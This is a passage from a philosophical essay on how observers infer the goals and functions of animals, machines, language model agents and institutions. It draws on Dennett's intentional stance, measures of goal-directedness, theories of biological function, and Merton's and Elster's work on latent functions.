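When a dog eats, people conclude that it wants food, not that it is trying to avoid food and failing, because they assume animals are fairly good at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*. They point out that people often agree about what others want and where others are being irrational. Observed behaviour and a preference for simple explanations can't produce that agreement alone, so people must share further assumptions.

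An assumption about someone's competence can be wrong. Computer models often assume that people usually choose the better option and otherwise err at random. Such a model works poorly for someone who makes the same mistake every time. If a man takes the slow road to work each morning because he has never heard of the bypass, the model will represent him as preferring the slow road. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices in a well-known gambling puzzle were rational, they got different answers, and some people changed theirs after hearing an argument.

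New situations also help, because explanations that fit the behaviour seen so far may make different predictions about them. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so it can learn nothing from experiments. A real observer may have seen the dog only during a few evenings of television, and could test the explanations by putting bacon on the kitchen floor. Someone can always amend an explanation that fails (the dog wants wet glass, but only where there's a picture of bacon), but the amendment makes it longer, and the original still didn't predict the result. Experiments also take time, and they never rule out the mirror image. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed that watching an agent in every possible environment can identify its reward function, apart from differences of scale, but their result assumes that the agent always acts optimally.

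An observer can also look inside the system, which Beer's black-box method rules out. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, whose full house loses only if her opponent, Bob, has four tens. That's unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that she will lose. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same move.

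Alice's program would settle what her purpose is, provided the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is an estimate of that chance. One version estimates it from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* a half. A brain has no labels, so someone has to work out what each part represents, usually by seeing how it relates to the world and to behaviour.

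Asking Alice would be easier, although she has an obvious reason not to tell the truth in front of Bob. Even an honest answer can mislead, because language often makes people state a desire more precisely than they hold it. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. Once people have stated a desire, they may feel bound to want exactly what they said. What someone says they want also needs some connection with what they do. A commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* imagines a robot that, when asked who should decide what it wants, describes a smarter version of itself that is nicer to strangers, and then goes straight back to shooting at blue things.

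### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett describes three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, one works from its material and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, one assumes it will work as designed, which is how people can tell, without opening an alarm clock, when it will ring. From the *intentional stance*, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

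For Dennett, a system really has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail, and nothing more is required. The lectern fails this test because everybody already knew it would stay put without attributing a desire to it. The stance works much better for a chess computer, because someone who assumes that it wants to win can narrow dozens of legal moves down to a few likely ones without knowing anything about its circuits.

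An obvious objection is that this makes goals depend on the observer. Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, suggested imagining Martians clever enough to predict people's behaviour particle by particle, as an engineer predicts a thermostat's. They would have no use for the intentional stance, so it seems that people would have goals for us but not for the Martians.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. Suppose Mrs Gardner's husband phones to say he is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human eavesdropper can predict that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way. It wouldn't see that the husband could have taken another road, or bought the wine at another shop, and still have arrived with the bottle. Dennett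 says that observers can choose whether to use the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective matter.

That's a good answer to the claim that goals are imaginary, but it doesn't show which goal a system has. Dennett accepts that two interpretations may predict someone's behaviour about equally well, and that there may be no fact about which is correct. He expects this to make little practical difference with people, because their behaviour is so varied that few interpretations fit it. But the mirror image fits however varied the behaviour is. Dennett can exclude it only through his rule that we should attribute to a system the desires it *ought* to have, such as those for food, comfort and survival. This rule is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say everybody needs.

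*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a LessWrong summary of Dennett's view, holds that there is no observer-independent fact about whether something is an agent, only a fact about how well the stance works for a given observer. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects that the stance implies nothing about how a system works inside. Dennett had described two robots, Ruth and Sally, that act like a woman named Mary. Ruth's internal processes match Mary's, while Sally gets the same results by a different kind of computation. Dennett would attribute the same beliefs and desires to all three. But Sally's delays and errors may differ from Mary's, so the inner workings matter for predicting mistakes. They also matter in unfamiliar situations, where a good record of past predictions doesn't explain why the next one should come true.

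### The robot that shoots at blue

Alexander's 2011 essay about the blue-minimising robot describes a case in which the natural goal fails such tests. Anyone watching the robot fire its laser would think its goal was to rid the world of blue. Alexander then puts it in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. The robot ignores the projector and shoots the hologram, which has no effect, and does the same on every visit. If someone fits a lens that makes yellow things look blue, the robot shoots yellow things and does not try to remove the lens.

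Shooting at the hologram proves little by itself, because a robot that wanted less blue would do the same if it mistook the hologram for a solid object. In that respect the robot resembles Kira. But teaching the robot exactly how holograms work would make no difference, since nothing it learns affects the laser, and this counts against its having that goal. Alexander admits that one could invent a more elaborate goal, such as minimising whatever the robot's current visual system shows as blue, but he compares this to drawing a curve through every data point.

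Dennett could agree that the robot has no such goal. "It shoots at whatever looks blue" predicts the robot's behaviour better than any goal does, so the design stance is better. But Alexander told his readers what the program was, and someone who saw only the shooting couldn't be so sure. In the comments, Wei Dai describes another robot that behaves the same way. It represents the world as a grid of coloured cells, always predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and prefers there to be fewer blue cells. This robot chooses its actions for their expected results, and you could tell it from Alexander's only by looking inside. Even then, as Dai points out, it's unclear what the robot "actually wants", because the real world isn't a grid of coloured cells.

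### Attempts at measurement

Some researchers have tried to turn Dennett's idea into a number. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, count a system as directed at a goal to the extent that the hypothesis that it is pursuing that goal predicts its actions better than chance. For a single decision between *n* actions, the score is

max over q of E[log q(action | situation) − log(1/n)].

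Here E is the average over what the system does, and *q* is a set of predictions derived from the goal. Each level of success, from the worst possible to the best, has its own set, which assumes that the system is otherwise as random as possible. The score uses whichever set predicts best.

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and can go either way. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictions also say 80%, and with natural logarithms the score is

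0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum, and so does one that always goes away from it, because the levels of success considered include the worst. This is the same problem as with the anti-rational dog. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give a mouse that avoids the cheese a negative score, which would amount to assuming that agents do better than chance at getting what they want.

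The measure deals better with the trick of defining a system's goal as its own actions. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets a perfect score for that goal, so MacDermott and colleagues recommend looking at effects on the world instead. They found that an agent's score fell when they made its task easier, even though it still performed perfectly, because succeeding at something easy is weak evidence of trying. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a related measure, which compares how likely a behaviour is under a more goal-directed way of generating it with how likely it is under a less goal-directed one.

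Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They consider a mouse with no cheese to find. Every path is then equally good, so a mouse that searches hard scores no better than one that wanders about.

The same thing happens with bacon on television. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a dog licks the screen on 90% of the occasions when it shows bacon, and that the glass starts dry each time. By this measure, the dog's purpose is to wet the glass, which scores about 0.37. Wanting bacon scores zero, because licking has no effect on whether the dog gets any.

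Now suppose the screen is dark half the time, and the dog licks it only 10% of those times. Licking wets a dark screen just as well, so a dog that wanted wet glass should lick equally often in both cases. The best single prediction for both cases is 50%, which is no better than chance, so the score for wet glass falls to zero. To give bacon a score, the observer has to describe the world as the dog sees it, where licking the picture yields bacon but licking the dark screen doesn't. If bacon is worth twice the trouble of a lick, it then scores 0.37. So the measure can handle the absence of real bacon, but only after somebody supplies the dog's beliefs.

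Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that anyone can say precisely enough what a goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, now or later. If there are two mice and one walks away from the cheese, it may be bluffing its rival or may just have a poor sense of smell. They conclude that a score describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

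This is right if "objective" means independent of every choice the observer makes. But once observers agree on the candidate goals and on what to record, they will all calculate the same score, and some candidates will do badly. The two sides are closer than the title of the critique suggests. MacDermott and colleagues say that their score measures the evidence that the chosen variables provide, and that a system may still have goals when this evidence is lacking. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures can be useful if people are open about the assumptions.

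Rajcic and Søgaard argue that examining a system's internals doesn't settle its purpose either. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than guessing. Other methods might still succeed, since the experiment tested only classifiers trained on raw weights. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal may lie partly outside the agent, as when a mouse is in fact searching for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow.

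Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had more success studying a network's activity as it ran. They asked a language model to move through a maze to a goal square, and trained a separate program to reconstruct the model's map of the maze from its internal activity. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map, so many failures looked like the result of mistaken beliefs about the maze rather than the lack of a goal. Some moves would have matched the map by chance, since there were only four to choose from. Simple attempts to alter the internal activity also didn't reliably change the model's behaviour, so it is uncertain whether the map guided it.

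Much of this research is about AI agents, whose goals people would like to know before relying on them. MacDermott and colleagues hope that a measure of goal-directedness would help companies monitor their systems, while Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to observe the systems in realistic simulations. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) follows Dennett in arguing that if it is useful to describe AI systems as agents, that is good evidence that they are agents. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such descriptions may come from the observer's own habits of interpretation. Observers can partly check for this, because a description that comes only from their habits shouldn't predict anything new. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this is harder with language models than with animals. An observer can assume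 that an animal's goals include feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating, and infer its beliefs from those, whereas a language model's goals and beliefs are often both uncertain.

### What the evidence can still exclude

Behaviour can't settle a purpose without some assumption about competence, but even a weak assumption lets us infer a lot. Suppose a dog tends to do what it expects will get it what it wants, and can tell when its tongue is wetting glass. If it ignores a dark screen, and leaves one showing bacon for real bacon on the floor, then it doesn't want wet glass. Anyone who still thinks it does has to add that it wants wet glass only when there is a picture of bacon on it and no real bacon nearby, which explains the behaviour by the bacon rather than the wet glass.

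The same observations fit several other goals. The dog may want bacon in particular, or any fried meat, or anything salty. A plate of unsalted chicken would help to distinguish these, and further tests could narrow the list, but never to a single goal described in every detail. An observer can reasonably stop testing when the remaining goals all lead to the same predictions about everything that needs predicting. Katlin can keep her breakfast out of Kira's reach without knowing whether Kira wants bacon or any fried meat.

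## Can a system have a purpose that nobody intended?

A heart has no beliefs or wants, yet nearly everyone would agree that it is for pumping blood. It also makes a thumping noise that doctors find useful, but nobody thinks hearts are for thumping. Both effects are regular, and on the usual biological account nobody intended either, so something other than intention must make pumping the heart's function.

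In 1973 Larry Wright, the philosopher who discussed the plankton, proposed that a function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives his 1976 version, in which the function of X is Z if and only if

- Z is a result of X's being there, and
- X is there because it results in Z.

Pumping meets both conditions, since animals have hearts today because pumping helped their ancestors. The noise a heart makes meets only the first. The philosopher of science Peter Godfrey-Smith was struck by how simple this definition is compared with those philosophers had got used to in the 1960s, which were at least six lines long.

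However, the short formula counts too many effects as functions. Suppose a man grips an electrified pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current flow, and he is still gripping because it flows, so the function of his grip would be to let electricity run through him. Wright conceded this and added that the effect must be a "virtue", which for natural selection means it is adaptive. The formula also has trouble explaining malfunction. If a diseased heart can't pump, pumping isn't a result of its being there, so the heart seems to have no function to fail at.

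Karen Neander avoided both problems in 1991 by defining an organ's function as whatever organs of that type did that helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so led natural selection to favour the genes for the organ. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping, because earlier hearts were selected for pumping. Some later versions of the definition count only recent selection, since a penguin's flippers descend from wings but are no longer for flying.

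Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, denied that a thing's function explains why it is there. We can work out a building's height from its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. In the same way, he argued, we can infer a heart from the circulation of the blood, but circulation doesn't explain why the heart is there. He made an exception for things that people put in place deliberately, such as a sundial's pointer. But suppose the pointer turns out to be a stone that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and local people have told the time by it for centuries. Telling the time is now the stone's function, but it doesn't explain why the stone is there.

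For Cummins, a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. A worker on an assembly line does many things, but her function is the task we have to mention to explain how the line makes its product. *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* applies this definition to the heart. The standard explanation of how the circulatory system can transport material includes the heart's ability to pump, but nothing about ancestors.

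Cummins saw that somebody could use the same kind of analysis to give the heart's noise a function, because the heart contributes the throb to the circulatory system's characteristic sound. He replied that an analysis is more interesting when the parts do simpler and different kinds of things than the whole does, and when their organisation is complex. An analysis that adds several noises together to get a louder noise does badly by all three standards.

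Cummins is right that this heart's pumping didn't put it in this dog. But the pumping of earlier hearts helped put it there, by ordinary cause and effect, so the comparison with a shadow doesn't seem to count against Neander's account. Cummins's own account has more difficulty with a heart that can't pump, because it requires a thing to be capable of performing its function. Godfrey-Smith prefers to keep two notions of function instead of merging them, which seems sensible because people use them to answer different questions. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, note that biomedical researchers usually want to know what an item contributes. The researchers find this out by altering or removing the item and seeing what changes, which they can do without knowing how it evolved.

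### The frog and the pellet

Frogs snap at small, dark things that move past them. In a pond these are often flies, but Bergman discusses the example of a BB pellet, which can set off the same snap. On Neander's account the frog has made a mistake, because swallowing pellets never helped its ancestors.

It is harder to say what the snap *is* for. Catching flies, catching food and catching small, dark, moving things would each explain why selection favoured it. Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes the same difficulty in dragonflies, whose neurons respond to small moving targets and steer the insects to their prey with about 95% success. The neurons were useful because the prey was nutritious, small enough and not poisonous. A history of selection therefore rules out the pellet but leaves several candidates for what the snap is for, much as experiments on a dog might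 leave both bacon and fried meat as candidates.

Cummins's account works less well for the pellet. The snap helps to explain how a frog feeds itself, but it also helps to explain how a frog in a laboratory fills up with pellets. Both use the same eyes, nerves and tongue, organised in the same way, so the standards that excluded the heart's noise don't exclude the pellets. An observer has to decide beforehand that feeding is the capacity that matters. Biologists have good reasons for this decision, but the account doesn't include them.

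Hill and colleagues offer a useful way of describing the frog's mistake. When a blood vessel is injured, cells called platelets start to form a clot, although they cannot detect the injury itself. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that injuries expose. Hill and colleagues call this kind of trigger a *marker*. A marker can set off the action at the wrong time, and other animals can exploit this by mimicry. Being small, dark and moving is plausibly the frog's marker for food, so we can say it snaps *at* such things *for* food. *How Frogs See the World* argues on other grounds that an account of what the frog's brain represents should include being small, dark and moving, and criticises the philosopher Ruth Millikan's influential theory for leaving these features out.

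The sight and sound of frying bacon may signal food to Kira. Licking presumably evolved to serve several functions, including feeding and cleaning, and it would have those functions whether she wants bacon, likes the taste of glass or licks by reflex. The functions depend on what happened to her ancestors, while her goal depends on her state this evening. Goals and functions can conflict, since a dog may badly want bacon that is too salty and fatty to be good for it.

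Biologists sometimes blur this difference deliberately. Okasha gives the example of female rats that kill their deformed young. A biologist may explain this as if the mother saw no point in feeding pups that would die anyway. This is a convenient way to describe why selection favoured the behaviour, but it doesn't require any rat to have had the thought. Okasha also points out that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* (johnswentworth, 2024), the speaker Ramana separates the criterion by which a process selects things from any goals those things have. Selection favours dogs that leave descendants, but a dog can want bacon and walks all its life and never want descendants.

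Organisms can have parts and habits that are for something nobody intended, because in this sense of "for", nothing needs to aim at the result. Institutions are more complicated because the people in them do have aims, and an unintended function has to exist alongside those aims.

### Rain ceremonies and feedback loops

The sociologist Robert Merton (1957), in *Manifest and Latent Functions*, wanted to stop his colleagues from confusing people's motives with the consequences of what they do. He called a consequence a *manifest function* if it helps a person, group or society to adapt and they intended it. He called it a *latent function* if it helps in the same way but they neither intended nor recognised it. (A benefit that people notice but didn't intend fits neither definition.)

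Merton's best-known example is the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, a Native American people. Meteorologists agree that the ceremonies don't bring rain. Merton thought that calling them superstition was name-calling and explained nothing. The ceremonies gather scattered members of the group for a common activity, which may strengthen the group even if it never rains. He also warned against assuming too quickly that a practice that fails at its official purpose must be due to "manipulation by powerful subgroups". A latent function is thus an alternative explanation to a hidden motive. A commenter named Ajb, whom Alexander quotes in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, similarly reads Beer's slogan as advice to reformers to find out what else a system does before they change it, in case some of it is worth keeping.

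Merton's other main example shows a gap in his idea. At Western Electric, researchers spent about two and a half years studying how lighting affected workers' output. Output rose when they increased the light and when they reduced it, and also in a control group whose lighting stayed the same. They considered only later how taking part in an experiment was affecting the workers' relations with each other and their view of themselves. These effects were real and unintended, but they don't explain why the experiment took place or lasted so long.

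Many social scientists have wanted consequences to do that explaining. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* mentions Émile Durkheim's claim that the division of labour exists in order to promote social solidarity. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, set a much stricter standard. For him, an effect explains a practice in this way only if five conditions hold:

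1. The practice produces the effect.
2. The effect benefits some group.
3. The people who carry on the practice don't intend the effect.
4. The group doesn't recognise that the practice produces it.
5. The effect keeps the practice going, through a feedback loop that passes through the group.

The first four conditions amount roughly to a latent function. Elster called the observation that institutions often have such effects the "weak functional paradigm", a term discussed in *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster* (2012), a blog post about one of his articles. The fifth condition turns this observation into an explanation because it plays the same role that natural selection plays for hearts. AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation*, a summary of another of his articles, reports that he called the opposite extreme "Malinowski's principle", after the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski.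 This principle holds that all social phenomena have beneficial consequences that explain them.

To explain the Hopi ceremonies by Elster's standard, we would have to show that the unity they create leads people to keep holding them. It quite likely does, since people who feel close to a group probably attend more often. But Merton describes only the benefit. We would also need evidence of its effect on the ceremonies, such as whether villages that lost their unity for other reasons also stopped holding ceremonies.

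Elster aimed much of his criticism at Marxists who assumed that every institution in a capitalist society serves capitalism and survives for that reason. If a government acts against capitalists' short-term interests, these Marxists can always say that it is protecting capitalists' long-term interests. Alexander criticises self-help writers for the same habit. They tell a student who keeps putting off essays that failing must secretly benefit him, perhaps as a rebellion against a strict father. Alexander thinks the usual cause is that people give too much weight to whatever is close in time. Both the Marxists and the self-help writers identify a possible benefit without showing that it keeps the institution or behaviour going.

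The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended Marxist explanations of this kind. Roemer (1986), in *Analytical Marxism*, describes Cohen and Elster as disagreeing about whether one must understand the mechanism before an event counts as explained. The history of medicine gives Cohen some support. William Harvey could argue in 1628 that the heart pumps blood round the body, and people could reasonably say that this was its purpose, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. But physicians had many hearts to compare, while a historian may have only one French Revolution, and finding the mechanism matters more when there are fewer cases.

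One can ask for a mechanism and still accept functional explanations. Schwartz (2022), in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Elster's mechanism-based view of explanation is a better basis for defending functional explanation than Cohen's law-based view. *Functional Explanation in Economics* makes the more modest claim that identifying a function can be an important part of an explanation without being the whole of it.

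### The bus and its exhaust

The fifth condition clearly distinguishes a bus system's two main effects, carrying passengers and emitting carbon dioxide. Carrying passengers helps keep the system going, because passengers pay fares and complain when a politician proposes to cut their route. If the buses ran empty for a year, somebody would soon question the spending. Emitting carbon dioxide doesn't help keep the system going, so a city can switch to electric buses without putting the service at risk.

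This isn't strictly the kind of case Elster had in mind, because the city intends to carry passengers and everybody knows that it does. The feedback loop still lets us distinguish carrying passengers from producing exhaust without relying on what anyone says they intend. It also explains why the size of an effect is a poor guide to purpose, since the exhaust could double and still do nothing to sustain the buses.

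The feedback loop may also give a bus system functions other than carrying passengers. Buses provide jobs, and if the drivers have a strong union, those jobs help keep the system funded. Providing jobs then seems to be one of the system's functions, even if nobody set up the buses for that reason.

A harder case is an agency that gets a bigger budget whenever the problem it deals with gets worse. Its failures help to sustain it, much as the current sustains the man's grip on the pole, but few people would say that the agency's purpose is to fail. Wright handled the pole case by requiring a benefit, and Elster also requires one. But the agency's failures do benefit its staff, who keep their jobs. The best reply is probably to specify whom a function serves. The failures may have a function for the staff and none for the public, but this doesn't mean that anyone is failing on purpose.

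Such loops are also easy to imagine, since anyone who dislikes an institution can think of a way its worst effect might help it survive. A claim that one exists needs the same kind of evidence as any other causal claim, such as whether funding rose after the failures and fell after the successes.

### What a system rewards

Organisations often write down how they reward people, which makes this feedback loop easy to inspect. A writer on the forum LessWrong proposes that the purpose of a system is whatever it rewards people for doing. The writer once worked at Meta, the owner of Facebook. Meta talks about building the future of human connection, but its managers judged employees by whether they got people to spend more time looking at screens and clicking on ads. The writer concludes that getting people to do this is Meta's purpose.

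The second example is a hospital where the writer knows a doctor. The hospital judges her by whether patients feel cared for, whether they get a diagnosis of something treatable, and how much it can bill their insurers, but not by whether they get better. On this proposal, the hospital's purpose is therefore to comfort, diagnose and bill patients, and any improvement in their health is a side effect. Google Search, where the writer also worked, does better because it mainly rewarded people for making search useful, while a separate team was responsible for making money from ads.

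The proposal avoids the worst results of Beer's slogan. Police officers sometimes shoot innocent people, but the writer is fairly sure that no department rewards them for it, so under the proposal, shooting them isn't the purpose of the police. Rewards can also help explain why a harm continues. The people in charge may not care about it, may be unable to do their work without it, or may be trying to stop it without knowing how. If they pay staff to reduce the harm, they probably care about it.

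But people often design rewards badly. They reward what they can count, and staff then try to raise the number while neglecting what it was supposed to measure. If the hospital paid doctors by results, those who took the sickest patients would earn the least. So managers whose only aim was to make patients healthy might still end up measuring satisfaction and diagnoses.

The writer replies that rewarding a stand-in is reasonable as long as the organisation also rewards the real goal, or at least checks for the obvious ways of gaming the measure. If it does neither, the writer thinks, one can't reasonably claim that the real goal is its purpose. This is too strict, because by that standard a manager who forgot to add a check would have changed the hospital's purpose by accident, and we could no longer say that she had wanted healthy patients but managed the hospital badly. We would learn more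 from what she does when somebody shows her that doctors are gaming the measure.

Rewards also differ between levels of an organisation. The writer says that the purpose of a political party is to collect donations, often by making people angry and afraid, because a campaign worker's salary depends on the money coming in. A commenter answers that a party seeks donations to win power, and power to change the country. The salary shows that the worker's job is to raise money, but that may be only a means to the party's goal. One could check by looking at where the money goes. A party that spends all its donations on an election is using them as a means, but the writer would have a stronger case if the party let them pile up year after year. A means can also become the goal, as another commenter suggests happened when parties came to depend so much on seeking power that only people who wanted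 power for itself were left in charge.

The proposal also does not apply to cars, since nobody rewards them. It is therefore more useful as a guide to where to look for evidence about organisations than as a general definition.

### When the members want different things

Looking at rewards doesn't help much when the people who set them disagree. Alexander raises this problem in discussing whether a system would give up a bad effect if it could. Suppose a charity could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive anything. The board, the junior staff and the donors might all favour this, but the chief executive might not. If the charity's actions are compromises among these people, there may be no answer to what the charity itself would do.

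One of Alexander's commenters had seen reports that San Francisco's homelessness charities had received billions of dollars while homelessness got worse, and thought the charities might exist to collect the money. As Alexander understands it, some groups build shelters, while others defend homeless people's rights, partly by stopping the police from forcing them into shelters. Both kinds of group do what they say they do, and their efforts cancel out. Someone who treated them as one system whose purpose was to preserve homelessness would be surprised by what either kind did next.

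Readers of the LessWrong proposal had a similar argument about California's high-speed railway. One had the impression that the project was mostly a jobs programme, and doubted that asking about the designer's intention would reveal this. He or she asked whether the designer was the administrators or the state legislature. A second reader answered that the railway clearly has no single purpose, and that it is a mistake to ask for one whenever something results from a compromise. A third guessed that some of its backers wanted better transport, some wanted jobs, and some wanted a big project to make their name. The first reader eventually agreed that the railway was a bad example.

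The second reader added that there is no standard way to combine the desires of several people into one. In an invented example, three equally powerful groups must choose between a fast, direct line, a slower line that stops in many towns, and no line at all.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | Fast line | Slow line | No line |
| Building workers | Slow line | No line | Fast line |
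| Taxpayers | No line | Fast line | Slow line |

The building workers prefer the slow line because it needs the most labour, and they prefer no line to a fast one because the money would then go to road repairs. The taxpayers think the fast line is cheaper than the slow one. Two of the three groups prefer the fast line to the slow line, two prefer the slow line to no line, and two prefer no line to the fast line. Each group's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences go round in a circle. What gets built may therefore depend on the order of the votes, and an observer who inferred the purpose of the whole system from the result would mostly be learning about that order.

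In cases like this, it is better to name each party's aim than to ascribe a purpose to the whole. If we say that the commuters wanted speed and the building workers wanted jobs, we can predict what each will do when somebody proposes a cheaper route, which we can't do from "the railway's purpose is jobs". Naming each party's aim also puts any blame on people who could have acted differently.

The same approach works badly for an organisation whose members cooperate. A hospital's surgeons, cleaners and accountants come to work for their own reasons, often salaries and pensions. A list of those reasons might omit the shared plan to treat patients, which coordinates their work. The plan survives when half of the staff leave, and even people who don't care much about it follow it, so it seems right to say that the hospital has a purpose. There is no sharp line between the hospital and the railway,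 but one test is whether the members would agree on what counts as failure. The hospital's staff would agree that a patient's avoidable death was a failure, while the railway's building workers might not mind if it employed thousands of people and never ran a train.

### What a stated purpose is worth

Most organisations state a purpose, and Beer advised people to ignore it. This throws away evidence, because a stated purpose helps to show which respectable purpose an organisation may have, even though it is poor evidence of whether the organisation has a respectable purpose at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a charity that exists to help the poor has a 99% chance of saying so in its leaflets, and that one that exists to enrich its chief executive has perhaps a 95% chance of saying the same. If the two possibilities started out equally likely, reading the leaflet raises the chance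 that the charity exists to help the poor from 50% to 51%. But the leaflet is excellent evidence that the charity isn't meant to protect whales.

Statements about a system's purpose are stronger evidence when a false one would harm the speaker or a true one is embarrassing. If a chief executive told the board in private that the charity existed to pay her, she would be very believable.

We can first compare the leaflet with what the charity rewards. Suppose 30% of honest charities give managers a bonus for each family they house, and only 3% of the other kind do. If we initially thought the charity had an even chance of being honest, finding such a bonus would raise that chance to about 91%. Finding no bonus would lower it only to about 42%, because most honest charities don't have one either.

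Donella Meadows judged a government's interest in the environment by how little it spent on it, which is reasonable if protecting the environment is expensive. But the size of a budget can mislead, because it depends on prices as well as aims. A bus company may spend a lot on diesel only because its buses need fuel. It is often more useful to look at what an organisation protects when money runs short. If a charity loses a third of its income and closes its shelters before it cuts the executive's salary, that choice is better evidence of its purpose than several years of its leaflets.

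The way a system responds to a known failure may be the best evidence of its purpose, because observing it resembles experiments in which researchers block an animal's usual route to a goal. Anyone who wants a result has to keep checking whether they are getting it. A charity that never counts how many people it has housed either doesn't much care about housing them or is pursuing that goal badly. Like the commenter Rob, a LessWrong reader thought that leaving a known failure alone for long enough amounts to approving of it.

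The same reader admitted that this can be harsh on the people involved. Failures also persist because of inertia, lack of imagination, and confusion about who should act and on whose authority. Before treating inaction as evidence of an aim, one has to ask who knew about the failure, whether they had the power to fix it, and what they would have had to give up to fix it. For example, a junior clerk's silence shows very little, but a director who turned down a free remedy three years in a row is harder to excuse.

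Even a sincere statement of purpose can go out of date. Another reader gives the example of a complicated tax code, which creates a need for advisers and software. When somebody proposes simplifying the code, the businesses that profit from its complexity resist. The legislators who wrote it may have wanted only to raise money fairly, and their preamble may record that honestly, but their intention wouldn't explain why the code is still so long.
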